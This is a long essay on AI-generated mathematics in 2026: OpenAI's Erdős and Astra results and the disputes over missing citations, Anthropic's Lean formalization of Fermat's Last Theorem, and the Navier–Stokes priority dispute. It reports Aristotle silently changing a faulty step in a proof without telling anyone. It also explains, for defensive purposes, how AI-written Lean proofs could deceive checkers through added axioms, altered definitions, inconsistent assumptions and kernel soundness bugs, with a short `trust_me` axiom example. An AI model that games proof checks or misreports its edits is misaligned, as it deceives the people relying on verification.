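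The group also improved the proof. The model's version used several primes, which required balancing their number against the complexity of the field. After reading it, Sawin saw that one prime was enough. Alon and colleagues work out an example whose exponent is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

The companion paper's account of earlier work is its most useful part for questions of credit. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a counting argument like the one in step 2, but needed only one number from it. The fields come from infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number fields that Golod and Shafarevich showed how to construct. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the disproof needs. Other mathematicians had used such towers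 to design codes and sphere packings. The new step was to let the degree of the fields grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

Melanie Matchett Wood, who also signed the companion paper, writes that the model's own paper does not appropriately reference this history. The omission did little harm in May, because OpenAI released the companion paper alongside the proof and anyone who read both could see where the ideas came from. Wood also thinks the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier and given them similar time, though nobody had a reason to assemble them without the model's proof.

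Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* pointed out that OpenAI solicited the experts' comments. OpenAI also chose whom to ask, which a journal would not let an author do. But the acknowledgements list no funding from OpenAI, and the paper includes criticism that a press office would probably have cut. Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna imagined that an AI might use their papers for headline results with large financial implications.

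OpenAI disclosed less about how it got the proof. It said it used a general-purpose reasoning model but did not name the model or give the prompt. It published an abridged chain of thought and success rates for different amounts of computing, but not the price of the original run. The model had worked on "a collection of Erdős problems", but OpenAI did not say how many the model had failed to solve.

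According to a footnote in the companion paper, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Those people could have added the missing references before release.

### Ten results on August 1

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed on August 1. This time the company named the model, an internal version of its forthcoming Astra. Astra found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and Astra then formalized each argument in Lean. The results range from sphere packing in high dimensions to the hardness of a lattice problem related to cryptography.

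| | Unit distance, May 20 | Ten advances, August 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unnamed | Internal version of Astra |
| Prompts | Not given | Not given |
| Cost | Not given | About $2,000 in tokens for all ten solutions |
| Number of problems tried | Not given | Not given |
| Reasoning | Abridged chain of thought | A later narration by a model |
| Main check before release | Outside mathematicians | Lean proofs |
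| Who traced earlier work | Mostly the companion paper | OpenAI's own manuscripts |

OpenAI's low cost figure covers the tokens "needed to find solutions", which appears to leave out attempts on problems it failed to solve. Willison (2026) complained on the day of release that OpenAI had not revealed its prompts or how many problems it had spent money on without success. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as confirming that the company had tried other major problems and failed.

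The technology company noze, in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), regards the formal proofs as the most solid part of the release and argues that they cost far less per result than a panel of experts. This is true for checking correctness, but Lean's kernel cannot detect a missing citation, because it accepts a valid proof whether the key lemma is new or ten years old. In May, the experts who checked the proof also recognised its sources. By relying on Lean in August, OpenAI lost much of this check on sources, and it seems not to have arranged a substitute on the same scale.

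OpenAI did acknowledge some of others' work. noze reports that the files credit two earlier Lean projects on sphere packing and record that OpenAI had contacted their authors. The chapter on Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about recovering a group from an algebra built from it, mentions a concurrent counterexample by Shuoxing Zhou.

### The non-sofic group

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that, according to experts who had read the nearly 250-page paper, two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without proper citation. The better documented of the two is the first non-sofic group.

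A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss later asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years, nobody found a counterexample.

The Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics (2026), where Gábor Kun works, explained how the new proof builds on two earlier theorems. Both involve expanders, networks so well connected that cutting only a few links cannot separate a large part from the rest.

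Kun's 2016 theorem concerns groups with a strong kind of rigidity called Kazhdan's property (T). If a finite network approximates such a group, then after a negligible change the network splits into separate expanders. In 2019, Kun and Andreas Thom, a professor in Dresden, studied good approximations consisting of a single expander. They showed that, in that case, any group that commutes with the rigid one must also have good finite approximations.

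The two theorems don't fit together directly, because Kun's gives many expanders and the later Kun–Thom theorem needs a single one. Astra's proof assumes, for contradiction, that a certain group is sofic. It then matches up the expander pieces of the group's approximation and extracts one to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies. But the group also contains a copy of Thompson's group V, chosen so that it commutes with the rigid part but lacks the finite approximations the theorem requires, so the group cannot be sofic. In OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, the narration of the model's reasoning, five of the chapter's eleven sections deal with getting from many expanders to one.

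So both ingredients already existed, but the proof combined them in a new way. Thom summarised it on the website MathOverflow and called it "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the result at first, but found it less novel once he read it as he would a human paper. He argues that the two earlier papers show that people had not reached a stalemate.

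It is less clear that OpenAI failed to cite them. On August 4, three days after the release, Kun's own institute reported that the manuscript names both theorems as the principal inputs to this part of the proof. Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas correctly, and he blames "the big PR machine" for how the company presented the result.

He objects to the original announcement's claim that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". For non-sofic groups, this is defensible only if "the main result" means the final answer. Kun and Thom had not found a non-sofic group, but only seven years earlier they had proved half of what the eventual proof needed. Most readers would have taken the claim to mean that the subject was stuck. OpenAI later changed the wording, and the announcement now calls each problem "long-standing"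 and no longer mentions a lack of progress.

Kun, Thom and Fournier-Facio later used the breakthrough themselves. MathWorld lists two August papers on further non-sofic groups, one by Kun and Thom and the other by Fournier-Facio.

### Two other complaints

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University made a more serious accusation. He told Scientific American that the new bound on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. Miller said that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised his research and was disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way". The magazine did not identify the argument, which makes the charge harder to assess than the one about non-sofic groups.

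An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. OpenAI planned "small updates" to the paper that week. The reply does not address Miller's 2016 paper.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen criticises the exposition of Astra's proof about games played with entangled quantum particles. In these games, two players share the particles but can't talk, and no strategy wins every time. Yuen proved in 2016 that if they play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning all of them falls at least polynomially as the number of copies grows. Astra proved that it falls exponentially. Yuen was gratified that the proof starts where his paper left off, but he says the write-up explains the routine setup at length and then introduces the crucial new idea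 in Section 4 as if it were obvious. First Proof's referees noticed the same problem in June. Such writing makes credit harder to assign, because a reader who can't find the new idea can't easily compare it with older ones.

### Does a missing citation amount to misconduct?

Miller is the only mathematician the article quotes as speaking of research misconduct, although the headline uses the plural "experts". US federal policy defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Plagiarism includes taking another person's ideas without appropriate credit, but only if the person did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error is excluded. The policy covers federally funded research, so it probably doesn't apply here.

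If Miller's description of the sphere-packing proof is accurate, then by the standard of the European Mathematical Society's code, OpenAI owed him a correction as soon as he complained, regardless of intent. OpenAI had published the paper on its own website, so no journal editor could insist on one.

Miller infers intent from a pattern that seems to him "completely systematic". Such a pattern shows that something is wrong with how OpenAI prepares its papers, but not that anyone there knew about his argument and left out the reference. The accusation also fits the non-sofic chapter badly, because that chapter names its sources.

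Recklessness is the more plausible charge. Wood had warned in May, in a companion paper that OpenAI promoted, that the company's model had omitted closely related work. The August announcement respectfully mentions the Leiden Declaration, which recommends a deliberate search for the sources of AI-assisted results. OpenAI therefore knew that its models' papers could lack important references. Whether it was reckless depends on how hard its staff looked for earlier work on sphere packing, which OpenAI has not described. On the public evidence, it is fair to call the sphere-packing paper "careless" and the original announcement "misleading", but Miller has not shown enough to support a charge of "misconduct".

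### When a model rediscovers an idea

Mathematicians often find the same result independently, and nobody calls it plagiarism. Wood explains that when a human leaves out a closely related paper, colleagues assume the author hadn't seen it, because professional norms require people to cite whatever influenced them. This assumption is harder to apply to a language model, which Wood describes as "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work".

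A model can have a paper in its training data without using it in a proof. After the August release, the mathematician Levent Alpöge gave Anthropic's Claude Fable the same ten problems, with a generic prompt and no internet access. According to thezvi, it solved five within a day, and Alpöge thought that only one of the five proofs, for a conjecture about volumes, was basically the same as Astra's. So two models that had presumably learned from much of the same literature mostly found different proofs. A proof's resemblance to an earlier paper is therefore some evidence that the model used that paper, since it could have found a different proof, but it doesn't establish that the idea came from there.

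The model's original reasoning would be better evidence. Wang thinks the chain of thought released in May probably shows that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. In August OpenAI instead published a narration, which a model later wrote from the chains of thought and the finished papers to explain the mathematics readably. The sphere-packing chapter describes a first approach that fell short and a second method that worked. A tidy account like this can't settle whether the model recalled a step from Miller's paper or worked it out afresh.

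The duty to cite earlier work doesn't depend on where an idea came from. A mathematician who rediscovers a lemma and then learns of an earlier proof has to cite it, even if the rediscovery was independent. Rediscovery can excuse a missing reference in the first version of a paper, but not in the next one. The origin of the idea does matter for the accusation of plagiarism, and for whether a company owes the earlier authors anything beyond a reference.

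In September, Thom asked whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to the training data behind the non-sofic proof. OpenAI told him that its researchers and agents had not seen his and a colleague's work before publication and had accessed no specific user data. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that Thom considered this answer misleading and that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts. The question remains open, and a literature search cannot settle it. If ideas can enter a model through private conversations, their source may not exist in any public document, and only the company can look for it.

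### Who answers for the omission

OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the ten results and credits the arguments to its system, but this leaves no one clearly responsible for the citations. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* points out that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher in computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human who takes full responsibility for all the content, and does not currently permit collective authorship. To publish any of the ten results with the ACM, OpenAI would have to name human authors, who would also be responsible for the citations.

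One reader of the blog argued that whoever gets the credit for a paper's strengths should also take the blame for its faults. By that standard, OpenAI would be responsible for the missing citations in August, since it gained the publicity.

This holds even if nobody at OpenAI knew Miller's paper. Staff who publish in ten specialised fields at once can expect not to know the literature, which is a reason to ask people who do. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, nine mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, has given advice on literature searches. OpenAI could have consulted Miller, Kun, Thom and Yuen, who are all active researchers. Yuen did receive a draft, but only a couple of days before the release, and he was too busy to read it. The unit distance proof needed nine people for an argument of a few pages. Giving all ten August results the same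 treatment would have taken several such groups and probably many weeks, but the problems had been open for decades and OpenAI had no obligation to release all the solutions on the same day.

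## Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: what a computer check establishes

On September 4, 2026, a month after OpenAI relied on Lean to verify its ten results, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and number theorists have had little doubt about it since, so the formalization is a good case for seeing what a Lean check adds when a theorem is already accepted as true.

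### Thirteen million lines in eleven days

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude's first attempts failed when dozens of agents working in parallel soon lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The company then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with his group at Columbia University. Prove2Me maps which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next and reuse what others have finished. The agents started on August 7 and proved the final theorem on August 17. They produced about six billion tokens (word fragments), and the finished proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems.

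People contributed almost no mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote the one-line statement of the goal and otherwise only commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Before AI agents began work on an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones early. The proof follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument.

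Anthropic disclosed more about this process than OpenAI had in August. It described the failed attempts and the human input, published excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and credited two earlier projects from which it had adapted 106 files. But unlike OpenAI, it didn't name the internal model or give a price.

Kevin Buzzard, a professor at Imperial College London, runs one of those two projects. He has £1 million of public money to formalize a more modern proof of the theorem over five years. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, describes how he first thought Anthropic's email came from a crank. When he later tried to compile the code, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Even on that machine, the code took nearly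 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

Buzzard doesn't think mathematicians learn much about Fermat's Last Theorem from the result. He was already 99.9 per cent sure that the proof was sound, and the formalization seems to follow the early literature faithfully. But he was excited that an AI could now formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics in 11 days.

### Buzzard's four questions

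In November, Buzzard set out four questions that people should answer about AI-written Lean code before they believe a theorem because of it:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim? If it doesn't, the proof may be valid but prove a different theorem.
2. Does the code compile? If it doesn't, there may be no complete proof.
3. Does the code prove that exact statement, with no altered definition or added axiom? If not, it may have assumed what it was supposed to prove.
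4. Do independent checkers accept the proof as well as Lean's own kernel? If only one program has checked it, a bug in that program could have let a false proof through.

The maintainers of a small website asked these questions about their own work, 26 Lean files behind pages that described results as machine-checked. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The sample is tiny, but the proofs were sound and the errors were mostly in the descriptions of them.

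### Matching the statement to the claim

Buzzard's example of a mismatch is the flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows 0. One way to write it in Lean is:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". The statement compiles, although it is false when a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3. One way to repair it is to require that a, b and c are positive:

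```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The flawed version is fairly harmless, since Lean will reject any proof of it. A wrong statement that happens to be true is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally added the condition n < 3 to the repaired version. No number is both at least 3 and less than 3, so the theorem would cover no cases, and Lean would accept a one- or two-line proof. In a December 2025 thread in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute warned that an AI could make a proof look believable just by putting inconsistent assumptions before the theorem, though he thought such cases had been rare so far.

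It is easy to check that the formal statement matches Fermat's Last Theorem, because Mathlib already contains a statement of the theorem that human experts have reviewed. Anthropic confirmed by computer that Claude had proved exactly that statement. A reader doesn't have to understand any of the 29,511 intermediate theorems. It doesn't matter if one of them means something odd, provided that the final theorem follows from it.

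Axiom's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to judge. Stating the theorem requires defining every group on the list, and Mathlib lacks most of the 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Axiom's statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code, in a file that imports more than 250,000 lines. According to Xena, about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. That is far fewer than the 43.1 million lines Axiom's agents wrote, but a specialist would have to read them closely. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

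He thinks Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a slip in the definitions had replaced one sporadic group with something else, the real group would be missing from the list. The theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and nobody could prove it. But a proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, which would add groups to the list and make the theorem easier to prove. A family defined so loosely that it included every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial. Someone therefore still needs to read the 5,600 lines, particularly the definitions of the infinite families.

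Even this evidence is missing for open problems, because there is no proof to test the definitions against. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib.

A matching statement also doesn't show that the proof in the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI asked to translate a written proof into Lean only has to produce something Lean accepts, so it can change the argument. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. Similarly, in the Erdős problem on matching integers, Aristotle replaced a faulty rule in ChatGPT's draft without reporting it. In such cases the theorem is proved, but readers of the paper may learn a wrong argument.

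Bastounis and his colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it is weak evidence of how often an AI will mistranslate an ordinary paper. Their examples are better evidence that such mistranslations happen.

### Compiling the code

When Lean compiles a project, it sends every proof to the kernel, which would reveal a missing case. For instance, Claude's main argument for Fermat's Last Theorem works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier formalization by other mathematicians covered every odd prime below 37, so the two together leave no gap. If neither had covered the exponent 13, the final theorem would not have compiled.

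Compiling a stranger's Lean code carries some risk because it can run arbitrary programs. Buzzard put Anthropic's files in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, in case they contained code that would delete his own files.

The size of AI-written proofs also limits who can check them. The Leiden Declaration's working group values proofs that any expert can check without proprietary equipment, but Buzzard could compile this one only on a machine owned by Anthropic, whose work he was checking. This matters less because Anthropic published the code and anyone can rent a similar machine, though few mathematicians will do so for a theorem they already believe.

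### Altered definitions and added axioms

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard ones. They let mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as equal when they group them together. An author can also declare new axioms, which makes it easy to cheat:

```
axiom trust_me : FermatsLastTheorem
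theorem flt : FermatsLastTheorem := trust_me
```

This code compiles, and Lean's editor puts blue ticks beside the theorem. But the command `#print axioms flt` lists every axiom the proof depends on, and that list would include `trust_me`. The command also shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`, a placeholder for unfinished parts of a proof, even if the `sorry` is in an imported file.

Five days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a subtler example in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A few lines of code earned blue ticks in Lean 4.33.1 by relying on a mismatch between two ways of computing in Lean. If someone asked for one character at an extremely distant position in a text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program gave the whole text. The proof used both answers to show that an empty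 text is not empty, a contradiction from which anything follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The proof relied on the compiled program's answer, which Lean's kernel accepted without checking, and `#print axioms` listed this assumption as a fourth axiom. The kernel itself had no bug in this case. Lean's developers merged a fix for the most serious part of the problem about three hours after the report and repaired the rest within five days.

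An AI could also leave the theorem's wording intact and change the meaning of a symbol in it. Lean's official guide recommends comparator for this, a tool that works in three steps:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Comparator compiles the AI's code in a sandbox and exports the finished proof, so that nothing the code does while it compiles can affect the check.
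3. It tests whether the AI's statement is identical to the one in the challenge file, including every definition behind it. It also tests whether the proof uses only permitted axioms and whether the kernel accepts it.

Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the guide in question, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may try to deceive. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. Its checks become stricter step by step:

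| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | An unfinished or faulty step in the theorem's own proof | Placeholders in imported files, added axioms |
| Printing the axioms | Placeholders and added axioms anywhere in the proof | Code that changes the statement's meaning or bypasses the kernel |
| Comparator with one kernel | Altered definitions and attempts to bypass the kernel | A bug in that kernel |
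| Comparator with several kernels | A bug in one of the kernels | A bug shared by all of them, or a wrong statement in the challenge file |

Buzzard ran comparator on the Fermat code, which passed. The tool would help less with the finite simple groups, because the challenge file would need all 5,600 lines of definitions and somebody would still have to confirm that they are correct.

### The soundness bug of July 2026

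The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" that contained no placeholders. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written by Chris Bailey. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a soundness bug, a fault that can let a proof checker accept a false proof.

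de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to the way the kernel handled certain definitions. In Lean, authors define a kind of object by listing the ways to build it. A tree, for example, could be a point with a list of smaller trees attached. To process a definition that refers to itself inside another one like this, the kernel creates an auxiliary definition. If part of the original served no purpose, it disappeared from the auxiliary version before the kernel had checked it. An attacker could hide a meaningless expression there and use it to prove anything at all.

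Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug made the old version wrongly accept the hidden expression. Nanoda's bug had been reported and fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example on July 28, and Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after he reported it. According to the release note for the fix, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could also get a false proof past comparator. But triggering it required a program that sent definitions straight to the kernel, because Lean normally rejects the faulty expression earlier. People writing ordinary Lean are unlikely to have triggered it by accident, so it gives little reason to doubt older human-written proofs. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem began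 ten days after the fix, and Anthropic also checked the result with nanoda.

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. Patrick Hulin had found another with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records the fix on July 22. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the kernel, all since fixed.

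### What independent kernels add

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a pessimistic lesson about independent checkers from the Collatz affair. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Lean has to store every proof in full so that a second checker can verify it, and this takes a lot of memory. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

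Better evidence for using a second kernel came two days later, when Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reported that nanoda caught every mistake that Selsam's search had found. This shows that a second kernel can block attacks that would fool the first, but not that nanoda has caught an error in mathematicians' everyday use, because people had gone looking for these bugs. Even the Collatz disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and the bug in nanoda was already fixed in the up-to-date version.

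A second kernel helps less if it copies the first. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because its treatment of definitions was translated from the official kernel's. Carneiro's longer-term aim is to prove that a kernel is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already exposed a soundness bug.

By October, Lean came with two kernels that have such proofs. Closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and proved it consistent. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking method can't accept a proof of a contradiction. A faulty compiler could still make the program misbehave, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into another language, Rust, and proved that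 the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A single command now checks a project with these kernels as well as nanoda and lean4lean.

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. But the circularity would cause trouble only if con-leche had a real fault and the official kernel had accepted a false proof that the fault didn't exist. That seems very unlikely. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

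Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, regards the fear of deceptive AI proofs as theoretical so far, having never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The blog post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* offers a wager that, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. A mistake in the statement now seems the more likely way to win the bet, since no number of verified kernels would detect it.

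The size of proposed libraries is another difficulty. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but Lean users have begun to propose libraries of more than a billion lines. De Moura acknowledges that the current way of running external kernels won't work at that scale. His team is working on a more compact format for exported proofs and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

### What Mathlib accepts

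Mathlib's reviewers ask for more than a correct proof. In a September 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Martin Dvořák advised that any proof that uses only the three standard axioms is good enough for most purposes, but that the proof itself matters if you want to contribute it to Mathlib. One reason, given by Arthur Paulino, is that a proof Lean needs ten minutes to check is worse than one it can check in two seconds. Everyone who compiles the shared library has to wait for a slow proof.

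Anthropic acknowledges that most of its Fermat code is machine-written and "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". Even if the code were tidier, its volume would be a problem. Mathlib has grown to about 2.5 million lines in nine years, and at that average pace its reviewers would need almost fifty years to take in another 13.4 million. So Buzzard still has work to do. His grant commits him to adding basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib and to writing a guide for exploring the modern proof, which Anthropic did not formalize.

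AI-written code therefore accumulates elsewhere. By mid-October, Tau Ceti had more than 3 million lines, already more than Mathlib. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization accepts any solution that is correct and passes comparator, and explicitly doesn't test whether the code is readable or reusable. The Lean community's forum has a separate channel for AI-authored projects, where Breitner announced one of his tools.

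This separation seems sensible. Anyone can safely use a theorem from Tau Ceti if its statement is clear, because the kernel has checked the proof. A definition is riskier to reuse. If a library defines a sporadic group wrongly, every later theorem about that group will be about something else, and the kernel will still accept the proofs. Mathlib's human review offers protection against such errors that more computing can't give an AI-generated library.

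Lean's developers accept some AI-written code. They ship con-leche with Lean and credit it to Claude, but they had Breitner supervise the work and they publish a proof that con-leche is consistent. Few contributions to a mathematics library could meet that standard, because no proof can show that a definition captures what mathematicians mean by a word.

### Believing a theorem that a computer has checked

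Thomas Hales, whose referees could not fully certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. On this view, a formal proof does what his referees couldn't by checking every step down to the foundations. Some mathematicians are uneasy that Lean's foundations differ from the set theory they learned. To reassure them, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate set theory into a logic like Lean's and back, if one also assumes that certain very large infinite sets exist.

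Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes theorems verified in Lean but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. If you doubt that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice, you can try to picture a third crossing, and failing will show you why the claim is true. Lean automates this skepticism, but reading its result doesn't give a person the same understanding. Friedman is also troubled that people call a problem solved on the day a company releases its proof, before mathematicians have had time to study it.

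Friedman's argument concerns understanding, and gives no reason to think that a checked theorem might be false. Mathematicians have always relied on authority in his sense, since they cite refereed papers they haven't checked. A Lean proof is arguably a better authority than a referee, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check without trusting whoever ran it first. His concern also hardly applies to Fermat's Last Theorem, which people understood long before Claude formalized it. It is more serious when an AI produces both the theorem and the proof, and there is no human account of them.

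A formal check can also help people decide what to doubt. Buzzard wants machines to go through the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures and results in his own field, where some papers assume results that are "known to the experts". He expects formalization to show exactly what those papers take for granted. Axiom's work on the finite simple groups has already done this for one subject, and group theorists can use the 34 repairs it needed as a list of places to look.

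## The Navier–Stokes announcements: priority and the Fields medallists' protest

On September 8, 2026, four days after Anthropic announced its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, OpenAI released a solution to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. Hardly anyone disputed the proof, because it came with a Lean check, but people argued about how OpenAI had come to attempt the problem. Hours before the release, a mathematician with closely related results had published his account of how OpenAI heard about his unfinished work and what it did next.

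### The version that OpenAI solved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. The problem is whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time, even though viscosity (internal friction) tends to smooth the motion. The official problem has four versions, and settling any one is enough. Versions A and B require a proof that the motion always stays smooth. Versions C and D require an example of a singularity in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force.

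OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up. Several terms in the equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. This resolves the prize problem, though it doesn't show that a fluid can develop a singularity with no outside force. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, the two mathematicians in the dispute, have since found singularities of that kind, as Tao reported in November in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

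### The programme from Madrid

Both teams relied on a method that Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Madrid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains how unusual it was. Since 2013, most specialists had used computers to simulate a likely singularity and then to bound every possible error in the simulation. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation introduced techniques that need no computer. In outline, using the description that Tao (2026) posted on September 8, the construction goes like this:

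1. Start with a smooth flow and add a small, localized ripple of much higher frequency.
2. Let the existing flow amplify the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the flow.
3. When the ripple dominates the motion, add a still finer one on top of it.
4. Repeat this infinitely often before a fixed time, so that the cascade ends in a singularity.

Each layer needs an outside force, and the infinite sum of these forces can be rough even if each one is smooth. The prize problem requires a smooth force. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained a singularity for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the force was rough.

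Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent most of a year trying to close this gap with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster describes the work as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. On August 15 they obtained a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster called the first model-written version of the proof "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two planned to spend weeks making it readable.

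### Ten days in September

| Date (2026) | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| August 22 | Lean accepts the proof for the Euler equations | Buckmaster |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears that two million-dollar problems have fallen and sets a new internal model on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | Buckmaster |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
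| September 6 | OpenAI finishes its Lean check, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI talks to Buckmaster | Both sides, with different versions of the talks |
| September 7, just before midnight | Buckmaster posts three results and his account of the talks | Public |
| September 8 | OpenAI posts its proof and Lean files | Public |

Both sides agree that a rumour prompted OpenAI's effort. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company was curious whether its models could do what Anthropic's had supposedly done. The rumour was wrong. Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved the Euler problem and believed they had solved an easier variant of Navier–Stokes, but they had no solution to the prize problem for OpenAI to copy. OpenAI could still have benefited from knowing their approach.

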